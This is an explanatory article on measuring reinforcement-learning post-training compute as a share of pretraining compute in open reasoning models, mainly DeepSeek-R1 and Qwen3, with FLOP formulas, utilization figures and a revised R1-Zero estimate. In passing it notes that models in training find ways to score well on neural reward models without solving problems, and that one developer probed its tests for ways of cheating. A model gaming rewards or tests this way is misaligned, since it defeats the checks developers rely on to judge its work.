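# Post-training compute as a fraction of pretraining compute in open reasoning models

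## Pretraining, post-training and the ratio between them

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long stretch of working before it answers. It is open if its developer publishes the weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, so that anyone can download, run and further train the model. The best-known example is DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Others include QwQ and Qwen3, from Alibaba's Qwen team. Developers build these models in two stages. A long pretraining run produces a base model, and post-training then uses reinforcement learning to turn the base model into a reasoning model.

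Laws in the European Union and the United States presume that a model is risky if its training used more than 10^25 or 10^26 floating-point operations, depending on the law. Anyone can download a base model and train it further with reinforcement learning, so the amount of compute this adds relative to pretraining can affect which models the laws cover.

### From base model to reasoning model

In pretraining, a model learns from a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports that DeepSeek pretrained DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue a text plausibly but has not yet been trained to follow instructions or hold a conversation. DeepSeek calls its base model DeepSeek-V3-Base and the version with further training DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-R1 was built from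 DeepSeek-V3-Base.

Base models can learn some reasoning before post-training begins. The preprint *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains in an appendix that the pretraining text contained a great deal of mathematics and code, including many written-out examples of reasoning, so the base model could already produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to work on. Some of the web pages also contained answers written by OpenAI's models, though DeepSeek denies adding such text on purpose. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a separate pretraining stage of about 5 trillion tokens in which the Qwen team raised the share of science, code, reasoning and synthetic text specifically to improve reasoning.

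Post-training covers all training after pretraining. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to reproduce the responses. Reinforcement learning follows, in which the model writes its own responses and a reward signal scores them. For chat models, the reward typically came from a second neural network trained on human preferences. In reasoning RL, it comes instead from a program that compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or compiles the model's code and runs it against test cases. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025), the *Nature* version of the R1 paper, gives two reasons for avoiding neural reward models on reasoning tasks. During long runs, the model in training finds ways to score well without solving the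 problem, and retraining the reward model to stop this takes a lot of computation.

DeepSeek first applied reasoning RL directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base with no fine-tuning at all, which gave a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero. It solved hard problems but mixed English and Chinese and was difficult to read. For R1 proper, the company went back to the base model and used a longer sequence:

- fine-tuning on a few thousand readable worked examples (the "cold start");
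- a round of reasoning RL;
- a second fine-tuning, on roughly 800,000 samples by the count in the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), for which DeepSeek had the model generate many candidates and kept the best, adding ordinary non-reasoning data;
- a last round of reinforcement learning that also rewards helpfulness and harmlessness.

The largest Qwen3 models went through four stages of post-training. The first two, a cold start and reasoning RL, taught the models to reason at length before answering, and the last two added a mode that skips this reasoning.

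Distillation is a shortcut in which a developer trains a model on the outputs or output probabilities of a stronger one. DeepSeek used it to make small reasoning models, and the Qwen team used it for the lightweight Qwen3 models. The student learns to reason from the stronger model's examples, so its reasoning depends on the reinforcement learning used to train that model.

### One step of GRPO

For reasoning RL, DeepSeek uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Reasoning RL repeats the same step many times, and Guo and colleagues give the settings they used for R1-Zero.

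The step begins with 32 questions. The model writes 16 answers to each, choosing tokens with some randomness so that the answers differ. Each complete answer is a rollout, and it can be up to 32,768 tokens long (65,536 late in training). A program then checks all 512 rollouts and gives each a reward.

Next comes the comparison within the group. For each rollout, the training software takes its reward, subtracts the average reward of the 16 answers to the same question, and divides by their standard deviation:

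A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Here r_i is the reward of rollout i, and A_i is its "advantage". Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and 4 of the 16 are correct. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one of the 16 is correct, its advantage rises to nearly +3.9, so a correct answer to a hard question affects the training update more than a correct answer to an easy one.

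Finally the software updates the weights so that the tokens in above-average answers become more probable and those in below-average answers less so. Two brakes keep the change small: a cap on how much any one update can gain from shifting an answer's probability, and a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. Then the next 32 questions come up. (In practice DeepSeek generated 8,192 rollouts at a time and spread them over 16 updates, which is faster but changes nothing in the logic.)

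If all 16 answers are right, or all 16 wrong, every reward equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the computation used to generate them. If the model solves a question one time in a hundred, a group of 16 answers has only about a 15% chance of including a correct one. The quality of the base model therefore matters a great deal. Ege Erdil of the research institute Epoch AI argues that reinforcement learning works far better on a base model that is already strong, because useful rewards are less sparse at the start.

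GRPO was a way to save computation. The older standard algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to estimate how well an answer is going. *DeepSeekMath* replaces that estimate with the group average, but this takes more rollouts. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that developers often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt than other methods, since an answer's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the other answers to the same prompt. Shao and colleagues drew 64 samples for each question. Rollouts also add computation that pretraining doesn't need. Pretraining uses existing text, while in reinforcement learning the model has to generate text token by token before it can learn from it, so the formula for counting FLOP needs an extra term for generation.

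### Counting the computation of pretraining

One FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. A FLOP count is the total number of operations and is easily confused with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed.

For a language model, a short rule gives the pretraining total:

C = 6 × N × D

In the rule C ≈ 6ND, C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (weights) the model uses for each token, and D is the number of training tokens. The rule goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). The forward pass, which computes the model's prediction, takes 2 FLOP per weight per token, one for a multiplication and one for an addition. The backward pass, which computes how to correct the weights, takes about twice as much, or 4 FLOP, bringing the total to 6. *CWM* (2025), a paper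 on an open-weights coding model, explains in an appendix that the backward pass computes gradients with respect to both the weights and the inputs of each layer, and that each of these computations is the size of the forward pass.

The two-to-one ratio is an approximation. Epoch AI found that it holds for most layers across different types of network when batches are large, but that the first layer is closer to one-to-one. Language-model pretraining uses very large batches, so the approximation is safe there.

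The rule's second simplification is to leave out attention, the operation that relates each token to earlier ones and takes more compute as the text gets longer. Kaplan and colleagues justified this for models whose internal width is much greater than a twelfth of the context length. DeepSeek-V3's attention mechanism requires unusually heavy arithmetic when the model generates text, even though its width of 7,168 seems to satisfy that condition easily. Epoch AI estimates that attention takes as much compute as the rest of the model at only about 5,000 tokens of context. Leaving it out hardly affects estimates for pretraining, but it matters for rollouts of tens of thousands of tokens.

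N also needs care. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model: most of its parameters sit in blocks called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Every layer of this kind has 256 experts to choose from and activates 8 for a given token, plus one that all tokens share. Of 671 billion parameters in total, 37 billion are active per token. Only the active parameters do arithmetic, so only they belong in the formula:

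6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Counting all 671 billion parameters would multiply the estimate by eighteen, to about 6 × 10^25, and wrongly place DeepSeek-V3 above the 10^25 threshold.

The estimate of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP has a 90% interval of a factor of three either way under the rules in Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page for its database of models, because DeepSeek reported both inputs directly. The hardware offers a further check. Pretraining took 2.664 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800 chips, which could perform about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP in that time at the peak speed Epoch AI assumes, 1.5 × 10^15 operations per second. The estimate therefore implies that training used around 23% of the chips' capacity, a share known as utilization. Large training runs typically reach 30 to 50%. Any hidden GPU-hours would make the true utilization even lower, which counts against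 many commentators' suspicion, after R1 appeared, that DeepSeek was hiding part of its training cost. Erdil thought the run looked, if anything, expensive for what it was.

### The post-training ratio

The post-training ratio, r, is post-training compute divided by the pretraining compute of the base model:

r = C_post / C_pre

DeepSeek-V3, the chat model that preceded R1, is a simple first case. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* lists 2,664,000 GPU-hours for pretraining, 119,000 for extending the model to longer texts, and 5,000 for post-training. The extension belongs with pretraining, which is also where the Qwen team puts its own long-context stage, but r is about 0.2% whether or not the extension is counted there.

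That figure is in GPU-hours, and r can change with the unit. A post-training stage that takes 10% as many FLOP as pretraining, but runs the chips at half the utilization, takes 20% as many GPU-hours. Generating rollouts loads the hardware differently from training on them, so there is no reason to expect equal utilization in pretraining and post-training. A ratio in money also depends on the rental price of the chips. DeepSeek assumed $2 per GPU-hour throughout, so for DeepSeek-V3 the ratio in money equals the ratio in GPU-hours.

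The boundary of the numerator, post-training compute, is also unclear. DeepSeek-V3's post-training included distillation from an early model of the R1 series, but the cost table has no entry for training that teacher. The boundary of the denominator, pretraining compute, is unclear because a model can learn some of its reasoning before post-training starts. The clearest case is Qwen3's reasoning-focused pretraining stage. For the largest model in the series, which has 22 billion active parameters, training on 5 trillion tokens takes about 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP. This compute counts as pretraining and lowers r, although the Qwen team used it to improve reasoning.

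The ratio r measures added computation, but it is a poor guide to added capability, as DeepSeek's intermediate results show. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong secondary-school students, Guo and colleagues report that R1-Zero scored 15.6% before reinforcement learning and 77.9% after it. The cold-start version of R1, fine-tuned on only a few thousand worked examples, scored 59.0%. Even with 10,000 examples of 8,000 tokens each, one pass over them would take about 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP, or some five millionths of the pretraining total. Most of the gain on this test therefore came at a negligible r. But the examples included cleaned-up output from R1-Zero, so producing them had required a full reinforcement learning run, which a ratio for the cold-start model alone would leave out.

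The Qwen team's small models scored higher after distillation than after the full four-stage training, both on the first attempt and with 64 attempts at each problem. Distillation took a tenth of the GPU-hours, so the better models also had the lower ratio of post-training to pretraining compute (r).

Comparing r between models can also mislead, because r depends on the base model's pretraining compute. Reinforcement learning worth 10^23 FLOP is 3% of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining, but only 0.25% of the 4 × 10^25 FLOP that Epoch AI gives for Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B. The two runs would be equally large, and the ratios don't show which base would gain more. Test scores aren't a reliable guide to r either. In the same analysis, Epoch AI cites reasoning models with strong results whose reinforcement learning took less than 1% of pretraining compute, and in one case less than 0.01%, after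 fine-tuning on the outputs of other reasoning models. An estimate of r has to start from details of the training run, either the number of steps, the rollouts per step and their length, or the GPU-hours.

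## How to count the compute of a reinforcement learning run

An estimate of a reinforcement learning run's compute starts from the number and length of the rollouts the model generated. Each token takes more FLOP than in pretraining, and the chips usually perform fewer FLOP per second.

### From rollouts to FLOP

Multiplying four quantities gives the number of rollout tokens:

D_RL = steps × questions per step × rollouts per question × mean rollout length

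The compute then has the same form as the pretraining rule:

C_RL = k × N × D_RL

Here N is the number of active parameters and k is the FLOP per parameter per token. In pretraining k is 6, and most published estimates for reinforcement learning use 6, 8 or 10.

Some developers use "step" to mean a round of generation, and others use it to mean an update of the weights. R1-Zero's training used each round of 8,192 rollouts for 16 updates, so multiplying the number of updates by 8,192 would overstate the compute sixteenfold. A developer can also train on the same rollouts more than once, in which case Epoch AI's formula counts generation only once and adds 6 FLOP per parameter per token for every further pass.

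Rollout length is harder to determine because the formula needs the mean, while developers tend to publish the maximum, which can be much higher. In the math, code and judging tasks that *RollPacker* (2025) measured, three quarters of the responses were shorter than about 1,100 tokens, while the longest reached 16,000. The mean also tends to rise during a run, according to *History Rhymes* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning systems.

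### Where 6, 8 and 10 come from

Generating a token takes one forward pass, or 2 FLOP per parameter. Training on it takes 6 FLOP per parameter, as in pretraining, and this includes a second forward pass. The second pass is needed because developers usually generate rollouts with fast inference software and compute the updates with separate training software, which has to process the text again. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) therefore counts 2 + 6 = 8 FLOP per parameter for each token. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) uses the same figure for a model with 124 million parameters.

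In GRPO's original form, the reference model adds a third item to the count: a forward pass over every rollout, which takes 2 more FLOP per parameter per token. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), which trained small language models on chess, counts 10 FLOP this way, or 8 where there is no reference model. It also counts the prompt as part of each rollout. This makes little difference for a short math question with a long answer, but it can matter for a coding agent that reads whole files.

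Other papers reach the same totals in different ways. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) uses the pretraining figure of 6, with no separate term for generation. *BREAD* (2025) also gets 6, from one forward and one backward pass per rollout. *Neural Thickets* (2026) gets 8 from one forward pass of the model, one pass of the reference model and one backward pass, which leaves out one of the model's two forward passes.

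Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek-R1 also uses 8 FLOP per active parameter per token, 4 for generation and 4 for the backward pass. Generation is set at 4 instead of 2 because DeepSeek-V3's attention roughly doubles the work at these rollout lengths. Adding a separate forward pass in training and a reference pass would bring the total to 12.

| Source | Forward passes of the model | Reference pass | Backward pass | k |
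|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* | 2 | – | 4 | 6 |
| *BREAD* | 2 | – | 4 | 6 |
| *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* | 2 + 2 | – | 4 | 8 |
| *Neural Thickets* | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Epoch AI, for DeepSeek-R1 | 4 | – | 4 | 8 |
| *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* | 2 + 2 | 2 | 4 | 10 |

The count can be inconsistent even within one paper. *sGPO* (2026) lists parts that add up to 10 but multiplies by 12 in its formula for the total. Still, changing the multiplier from 6 to 10 raises an estimate by a factor of only 1.7. A wrong guess about the number or length of the rollouts can cause a much larger error.

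### Attention, judges and discarded rollouts

The figures of 2 and 6 leave out attention. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI infrastructure, includes it. Leaving aside the small correction for the embedding table, its estimate for generating one token is:

FLOP per token = 2N + 4 × layers × heads × head size × context length

Attention compute and the compute for the rest of the model are both three times as large in training as in generation, so attention adds the same percentage to each phase. In a dense model with 32 billion parameters, 64 layers, and 40 attention heads of size 128, attention uses as much compute as the rest of the model at a context of about 49,000 tokens. This is close to the 50,000 that Epoch AI gives for Meta's Llama 3 70B, and ten times the figure for DeepSeek-V3. Over a rollout of 10,000 tokens, the average context is 5,000, so attention adds about 10%. Over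 32,000 tokens, it adds about a third.

Computing the reward can take almost no compute or a substantial amount. A program that compares a final answer with the known solution uses a negligible amount. For tasks without a checkable answer, developers often use a second language model as a judge. Patel and AJ (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, an analysis for the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, note that Qwen3's training combined rule-based rewards with judges, some with a reference answer and some without. A judge of 7 billion parameters, the size in RollPacker's experiments, adds about 4% when it reads the rollouts of a 32-billion-parameter model. A judge as large as the model that writes out reasoning as long as the rollout adds 4 FLOP per parameter per token, raising the total from 10 to 14.

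*Neural Thickets* puts PPO's total at 14 if the critic (PPO's second network) is the same size as the model, again without counting generation separately. *Jet-RL* (2026) describes the standard PPO pipeline as four models, one that generates the rollouts and three that evaluate them before the update.

Some rollouts never reach the update at all. Many systems throw away groups whose answers all earn the same reward, which are useless to GRPO, and generate replacements. *ROSE* (2026), a paper on training agents, describes how sparse rewards make these groups common and how systems respond by sampling more rollouts than they need. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) keeps the two kinds of token apart:

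C_RL = 2 × N × D_sampled + 6 × N × D_updated

If the developer discards half of the rollouts, each token that reaches the update takes 10 FLOP per parameter instead of 8, and if it discards three quarters, each takes 14. An estimate therefore depends on whether the developer's published batch size refers to rollouts before or after filtering.

### Why generation keeps chips less busy

To get from FLOP to GPU-hours, divide by the work a chip actually does in an hour:

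GPU-hours = FLOP / (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600)

Multiplying chip-hours by the hourly rental price gives the cost in money. A chip's peak throughput depends on numerical precision. Denain and Wu of Epoch AI, in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026), use 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second for an H800 chip in 16-bit arithmetic and 1.513 × 10^15 in 8-bit. DeepSeek-V3's pretraining utilization is 23% of the 8-bit peak but 35% of the 16-bit peak, so a comparison between pretraining and reinforcement learning needs the same peak for both.

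Generation is slow for its FLOP because the model produces one token at a time. *TIDE* (2026) explains that the chip has to load all the model's weights from memory for each token, so memory speed usually limits generation, while arithmetic speed limits training. *EfficientRollout* (2026) models the time as the slower of the two:

time ≈ max(FLOP / arithmetic speed, bytes moved / memory speed)

Nvidia's H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations and read 3.3 × 10^12 bytes per second. In the time it takes to read one 2-byte weight, it could perform about 600 operations, but a single rollout needs only 2. It must therefore process about 300 rollouts at once to keep its arithmetic units busy. With 16 rollouts, utilization can't exceed about 5%. In training, the text is already complete, so the chip can process thousands of tokens in parallel each time it reads the weights. The reference pass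 also processes tokens in parallel, so it takes much less time than generation even though it uses as many FLOP.

Generating more rollouts together speeds up generation. In *BroRL* (2025), larger groups per question raised the rate from 36.5 to 72.4 samples per second on the same hardware. But the chip has to hold and read separate stored attention data (the KV cache) for each unfinished rollout, which limits how many rollouts fit. Memory is usually what limits generation at long contexts, but according to Epoch AI, the limit for DeepSeek-V3 is arithmetic, because its attention requires a lot of it.

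Uneven rollout lengths leave chips idle in a synchronous system, because the update waits until the last rollout has finished. *RollPacker* recorded chip activity near 80% at the start of generation, and then zero on chips that had finished their share. Chip activity here means the share of a chip's processing units that are active, which is a poor measure of how much arithmetic they do. *History Rhymes* found that the first chip to finish sat idle for about 76% of the generation phase. In the traces of *BatchGen* (2026), the last eight or fewer rollouts, each longer than 40,000 tokens, took up 30 to 80% of generation time.

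The loss isn't always that large. *TIDE* measured a system on H200 chips that reached 84% of the best possible generation speed, and put the waste at 8.4% of the run's GPU-hours. But that best possible speed is itself limited by memory, so even a perfectly scheduled system would leave much of the chips' arithmetic capacity unused.

### Measured and assumed utilization

With k at 8, generation accounts for a quarter of the FLOP but a much larger share of the time. That share was nearly 70% in *EfficientRollout*, and 84% for code and 91% for math in *History Rhymes*, where responses could run to 16,000 tokens. If the rest of the time is spent training at 35% utilization, overall utilization is about 14%, 7% and 4%, respectively. The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) measured a lower share for generation on shorter, production-style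 responses, and the share rose as responses got longer, so no single utilization figure will suit every run.

Generation also gets most of the hardware. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on a family of open models, lists 20 eight-chip nodes for generation and 8 for training in the reinforcement learning of the 32-billion-parameter model. The training nodes still spent 75% of their time waiting for rollouts. The report estimates that generation used about 5 times as much compute as training, measured by how long the chips were busy, although its node counts and waiting time suggest 10 times. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the estimate is 14 times. Measured in FLOP, training used more compute than generation, because training on a token takes three times as many FLOP as generating it.

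Agents add another delay because the chips wait for tools and tests to run. Kang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *ThunderSync*, trained a 27-billion-parameter model on software tasks, with four chips generating rollouts and four computing updates. In the synchronous version, the training chips were idle for 49.5% of each step and reached 24.0% utilization. Overlapping generation and training raised utilization to 45.4%, but some of the rollouts used for training then came from slightly older weights. A sparse model with about 3 billion active parameters reached only 12.2% utilization in the synchronous version.

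These percentages cover only the training chips. If generation took a third as many FLOP as training, the rollout chips in the synchronous runs would have run at about 8% utilization for the larger model and 4% for the sparse one. The averages over all eight chips would be 16% and 8%. *Planner-R1* (2025) notes that the utilization reported by verl, a widely used open-source framework for reinforcement learning, covers only the updates. A compute estimate based on that figure therefore omits generation and the reference pass.

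For their cost estimates, Denain and Wu assume 15–35% utilization for pretraining and fine-tuning and 5–20% for reinforcement learning, but their appendix gives 1–10% for reinforcement learning, as the 10th and 90th percentiles of the simulation. The measurements above fit the main-text range better, at least for well-run systems, though a poorly balanced one could fall below 5%. If we use the geometric mean of each range's endpoints, r in GPU-hours is about 2.3 times r in FLOP with the main-text range for reinforcement learning and about 7 times with the appendix range.

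### One run in three units

Consider an invented dense model with 32 billion parameters whose pretraining took 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which corresponds to about 18 trillion tokens. Its developer runs 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning with 512 rollouts per step and a mean length of 10,000 tokens. That makes 5.12 billion rollout tokens. With a reference model, k is 10:

10 × 32 billion × 5.12 billion = 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP

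The ratio r is therefore about 0.05%. We now assume H800 chips with a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, 35% utilization in pretraining and 5% in reinforcement learning, and a price of $2 per GPU-hour.

| Unit | Pretraining | Reinforcement learning | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP | 3.5 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^21 | 0.05% |
| GPU-hours | 2.8 million | 9,200 | 0.33% |
| Money | $5.6 million | $18,000 | 0.33% |

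The ratio in GPU-hours is seven times the ratio in FLOP because utilization is 35% in pretraining and 5% in rollout generation. If rollout utilization were 1%, the low end in Denain and Wu's appendix, the same rollouts would take 46,000 GPU-hours, and r would be 1.6% in GPU-hours but still 0.05% in FLOP. To reach 10% in FLOP, the developer would have to generate about 1.1 trillion rollout tokens, more than 200 times as many as in this example.

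The price of $2 is an assumption, and Denain and Wu allow for a range of $1.50 to $3.00. Some post-training compute is even cheaper. Patel and AJ report that at least one laboratory generates synthetic data on inference chips that would otherwise be idle outside peak hours, so this compute costs it almost nothing extra. By contrast, agents' environments mostly run on ordinary CPU servers, which cost money but aren't included in a count of GPU FLOP.

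### What belongs in the numerator

So far the numerator contains only the reinforcement learning run, but other work behind the same model can easily take more compute. Suppose the developer first fine-tuned the invented model twice over on a million worked examples of 8,000 tokens each. This takes 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP, almost double the reinforcement learning. The model may also have written those examples itself, with four attempts for each one kept. *Reuse your FLOPs* counts 2 FLOP per parameter per token for all such attempts, including the failures.

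Choosing the questions also takes compute. *sGPO* has the model answer every candidate question eight times before training. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes starting with more than a million math and science questions and removing, among others, those the initial model could often solve with little thinking. Reflection also discarded terminal tasks that a strong model failed to solve in repeated attempts, and ran an adversarial agent against the tests to find ways of cheating. Qwen3's reasoning RL used fewer than 4,000 question-answer pairs, but Patel and AJ point out that finding questions of the right difficulty takes repeated inference on many more.

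Adding these items to the invented example one at a time gives:

| Item added | FLOP | r so far |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning run | 1.6 × 10^21 | 0.05% |
| Fine-tuning on 1 million examples, two passes | 3.1 × 10^21 | 0.13% |
| Writing four candidates for each example | 2.0 × 10^21 | 0.19% |
| Eight trial answers of 10,000 tokens to each of 1 million questions | 5.1 × 10^21 | 0.34% |
| Reinforcement learning of a stronger teacher model | 1.0 × 10^23 | 3.2% |

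The final row assumes that the examples came from a teacher whose own reinforcement learning took 10^23 FLOP. Including that compute raises r almost tenfold, but doing so is debatable because a teacher can supply examples to many students, and adding all its compute to each student's total would count the same compute several times. If post-training means all training after pretraining, only the first two rows clearly belong in r, for a total of 0.13%. The wider count better measures the compute needed to build the model from scratch. Laws with compute thresholds have their own rules for which compute to count.

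Some training falls between pretraining and reinforcement learning. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* compares runs that use a "midtraining" corpus before reinforcement learning with runs that mix the corpus into pretraining and reinforcement learning. Compute spent on the same text can therefore count toward either the numerator or the denominator of r. The paper avoids this problem by comparing the runs' total compute across all stages, and separately shows how much each run used beyond their shared pretraining.

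Failed runs and experiments are the largest item in a developer's research budget and the hardest to attribute to a particular model. Denain and Wu compared the cost of final training runs, including their post-training, with total spending on R&D compute. Their figures came from Epoch AI's earlier estimate for OpenAI and from stock-exchange filings by the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai.

| Company | Compute spending on research and development | Share spent on final training runs |
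|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (Q4 2024 to Q3 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (H2 2024 to H1 2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

Total spending was thus about 4 to 10 times the cost of the final runs. The final runs' share of spending is least certain for MiniMax, because about 40% of its estimated training cost comes from one video model, Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu estimated that model's cost at between $5 million and $51 million. Excluding the Hailuo models lowers the share to about 12%, but this is a lower bound because the total still includes research on those models.

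The shares are also measured in money, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP. The filings don't show how much of the experimentation went into post-training. If experiments multiplied the cost of both stages by the same factor, counting them would leave r unchanged. If a developer took an existing base model and did all its experiments on post-training, counting them could raise r, measured in money, by a factor of 4 to 10, assuming its final runs took a similar share of its budget.

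## DeepSeek-R1: the first estimate and the figures disclosed later

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, its paper gave neither the batch size nor the cost of the reinforcement learning. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI used assumptions in place of the missing numbers and estimated that the main reinforcement learning run had taken about 20% as much compute as pretraining. DeepSeek published the numbers in *Nature* in September 2025. By those numbers, R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took about 0.4% as much compute as pretraining, measured in FLOP. All the listed work on R1-Zero and R1 together took 5.5% as many GPU-hours as pretraining.

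### The estimate of January 2025

Erdil estimated the compute used to train R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3-Base. He read two of the four inputs off the paper's graphs and took the other two from DeepSeek's earlier work on GRPO.

| Input | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 8,000 | Graphs in the R1 paper |
| Questions per step | 1,024 | DeepSeek's earlier work |
| Rollouts per question | 64 | DeepSeek's earlier work |
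| Mean rollout length | 4,000 tokens | A graph in the R1 paper |

At 8 FLOP per active parameter per token, these inputs give:

8,000 × 1,024 × 64 × 4,000 = 2.1 trillion tokens

8 × 37 billion × 2.1 trillion = 6.2 × 10^23 FLOP

Epoch AI gives the result as 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP, which is 19% of the 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for V3's pretraining. Erdil rounded the pretraining figure to 3 × 10^24, which makes it 20%. He called the batch size the biggest source of uncertainty and wrote that DeepSeek might well have used 512 questions per step, which would have halved the result.

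Erdil tested the estimate in two ways. The first was the time needed to generate the tokens. At 4,000 tokens per step, 8,000 steps require the model to generate 32 million tokens in sequence, which takes seven to eight days at the roughly 50 tokens per second at which DeepSeek served R1 to customers. The second was the price of the tokens. DeepSeek sold V3's output at $1.10 per million tokens, so generating 2 trillion tokens should have cost it at most $2.2 million, or $600,000 at the discounted price of $0.30. Both results looked reasonable, but neither test could reveal a wrong batch size. The sequential time is the same whether the model generates 500 or 65,000 rollouts in parallel, and the price test takes the estimate's 2 trillion tokens as given.

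Erdil estimated that the run cost about $1 million, assuming that reinforcement learning used the chips as efficiently as pretraining had. He thought it unrealistic that utilization had fallen to around 5%, the level at which reinforcement learning would have cost as much as pretraining. He had less information about R1's own training and said it might have cost another $1 million. Since the batch size was also a guess, he kept $1 million as his estimate for everything after pretraining and thought it about equally likely to be too high or too low.

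### What DeepSeek disclosed

Guo and colleagues report in the *Nature* paper that R1-Zero's training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 rollouts per question. A step here means one update of the weights. The revised preprint of *DeepSeek-R1* gives the same numbers. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek clarified technical details in response to peer review. The total number of rollouts is:

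10,400 × 32 × 16 = 5.3 million

Erdil's inputs had implied 524 million.

One of the disclosed numbers doesn't fit the others. The full run had 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, or 333,000 questions counting repeats. DeepSeek describes this as 1.6 passes through the training set, which implies a set of about 208,000 questions. But the supplement to the *Nature* paper lists only 80,000 reasoning questions, or 88,000 with a group of bug-fixing problems that the list's total omits. The list may describe R1's data, and R1-Zero may have used a larger set. If the list does apply to R1-Zero and the 1.6 passes are right, the run used about 141,000 questions counting repeats, and its compute was less than half of the estimate below. Either way, the count is far below Erdil's, whose 1,024 questions per step would have taken the model through 88,000 questions 93 times.

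The supplement also contains a cost table. Guo and colleagues list three items:

| Item | Chips and time | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 512 chips for about 198 hours | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the fine-tuning data | – | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 512 chips for about 80 hours | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | | 147,000 | $294,000 |

V3's pretraining took 2.664 million GPU-hours, so r is 5.5% for the total and 3.8% for R1-Zero alone. The text gives the duration of R1's training as "about 4 days, or roughly 80 hours", but four full days would be 96 hours. Using 96 hours would add 8,000 GPU-hours and raise the total r to 5.8%.

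### Counting R1-Zero's rollouts again

Only the mean rollout length remains unknown. Guo and colleagues plot the average response length over the course of training, so any estimate of the mean for the whole run depends on how one reads that curve. Erdil estimated from the version in the first preprint that responses averaged about 4,000 tokens over 8,000 steps and reached about 8,000 tokens by the end of those steps. After step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the length limit to 65,536 tokens, and the responses became much longer.

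If the first 8,200 steps averaged 4,000 tokens, the last 2,200 would have needed to average about 23,000 to bring the mean for the run up to 8,000. An average of 12,000 over those last steps would give a mean of about 5,700 for the run.

The data for R1's second fine-tuning also gives an indication of response length. DeepSeek generated most of the reasoning samples with R1 after its first round of reinforcement learning, and the roughly 627,000 samples it kept average about 6,500 tokens, according to the supplement's figures. DeepSeek discarded wrong answers and hard-to-read ones, such as those that mixed languages or had very long paragraphs, so the average before filtering was probably higher. A mean of 8,000 tokens for R1-Zero therefore looks reasonable, perhaps a little high, and 5,000 to 12,000 is a sensible range. Prompts add little, averaging 122 tokens in the math set and about 420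 in the logic set.

With 8,000 tokens and Erdil's 8 FLOP per parameter per token, the new count is:

5.3 million × 8,000 = 43 billion tokens

8 × 37 billion × 43 billion = 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP

This is 0.4% of pretraining.

DeepSeek describes its software as including both a reference pass and a separate training module, which suggests a multiplier of 12. With that multiplier, the same 43 billion tokens take 1.9 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.6% of pretraining compute. Across the range of lengths and both multipliers, r runs from 0.2% to 0.9%.

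The length limits also cap the token count. If every rollout had reached its limit, the model would have generated 211 billion tokens, a tenth of the 2.1 trillion in Erdil's estimate. Attention takes more compute at such lengths, but even at 20 FLOP per parameter per token, the run would have taken 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, or 4.8% of pretraining. At the disclosed batch size, no rollout length that DeepSeek allowed could bring r close to 20%.

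### Why the two counts differ fiftyfold

Almost all of the difference comes from the batch. Erdil assumed 65,536 rollouts per step, and DeepSeek used 512, which makes a factor of 128. His lower figures for the number of steps and the rollout length offset part of this:

128 × (8,000 / 10,400) × (4,000 / 8,000) = 49

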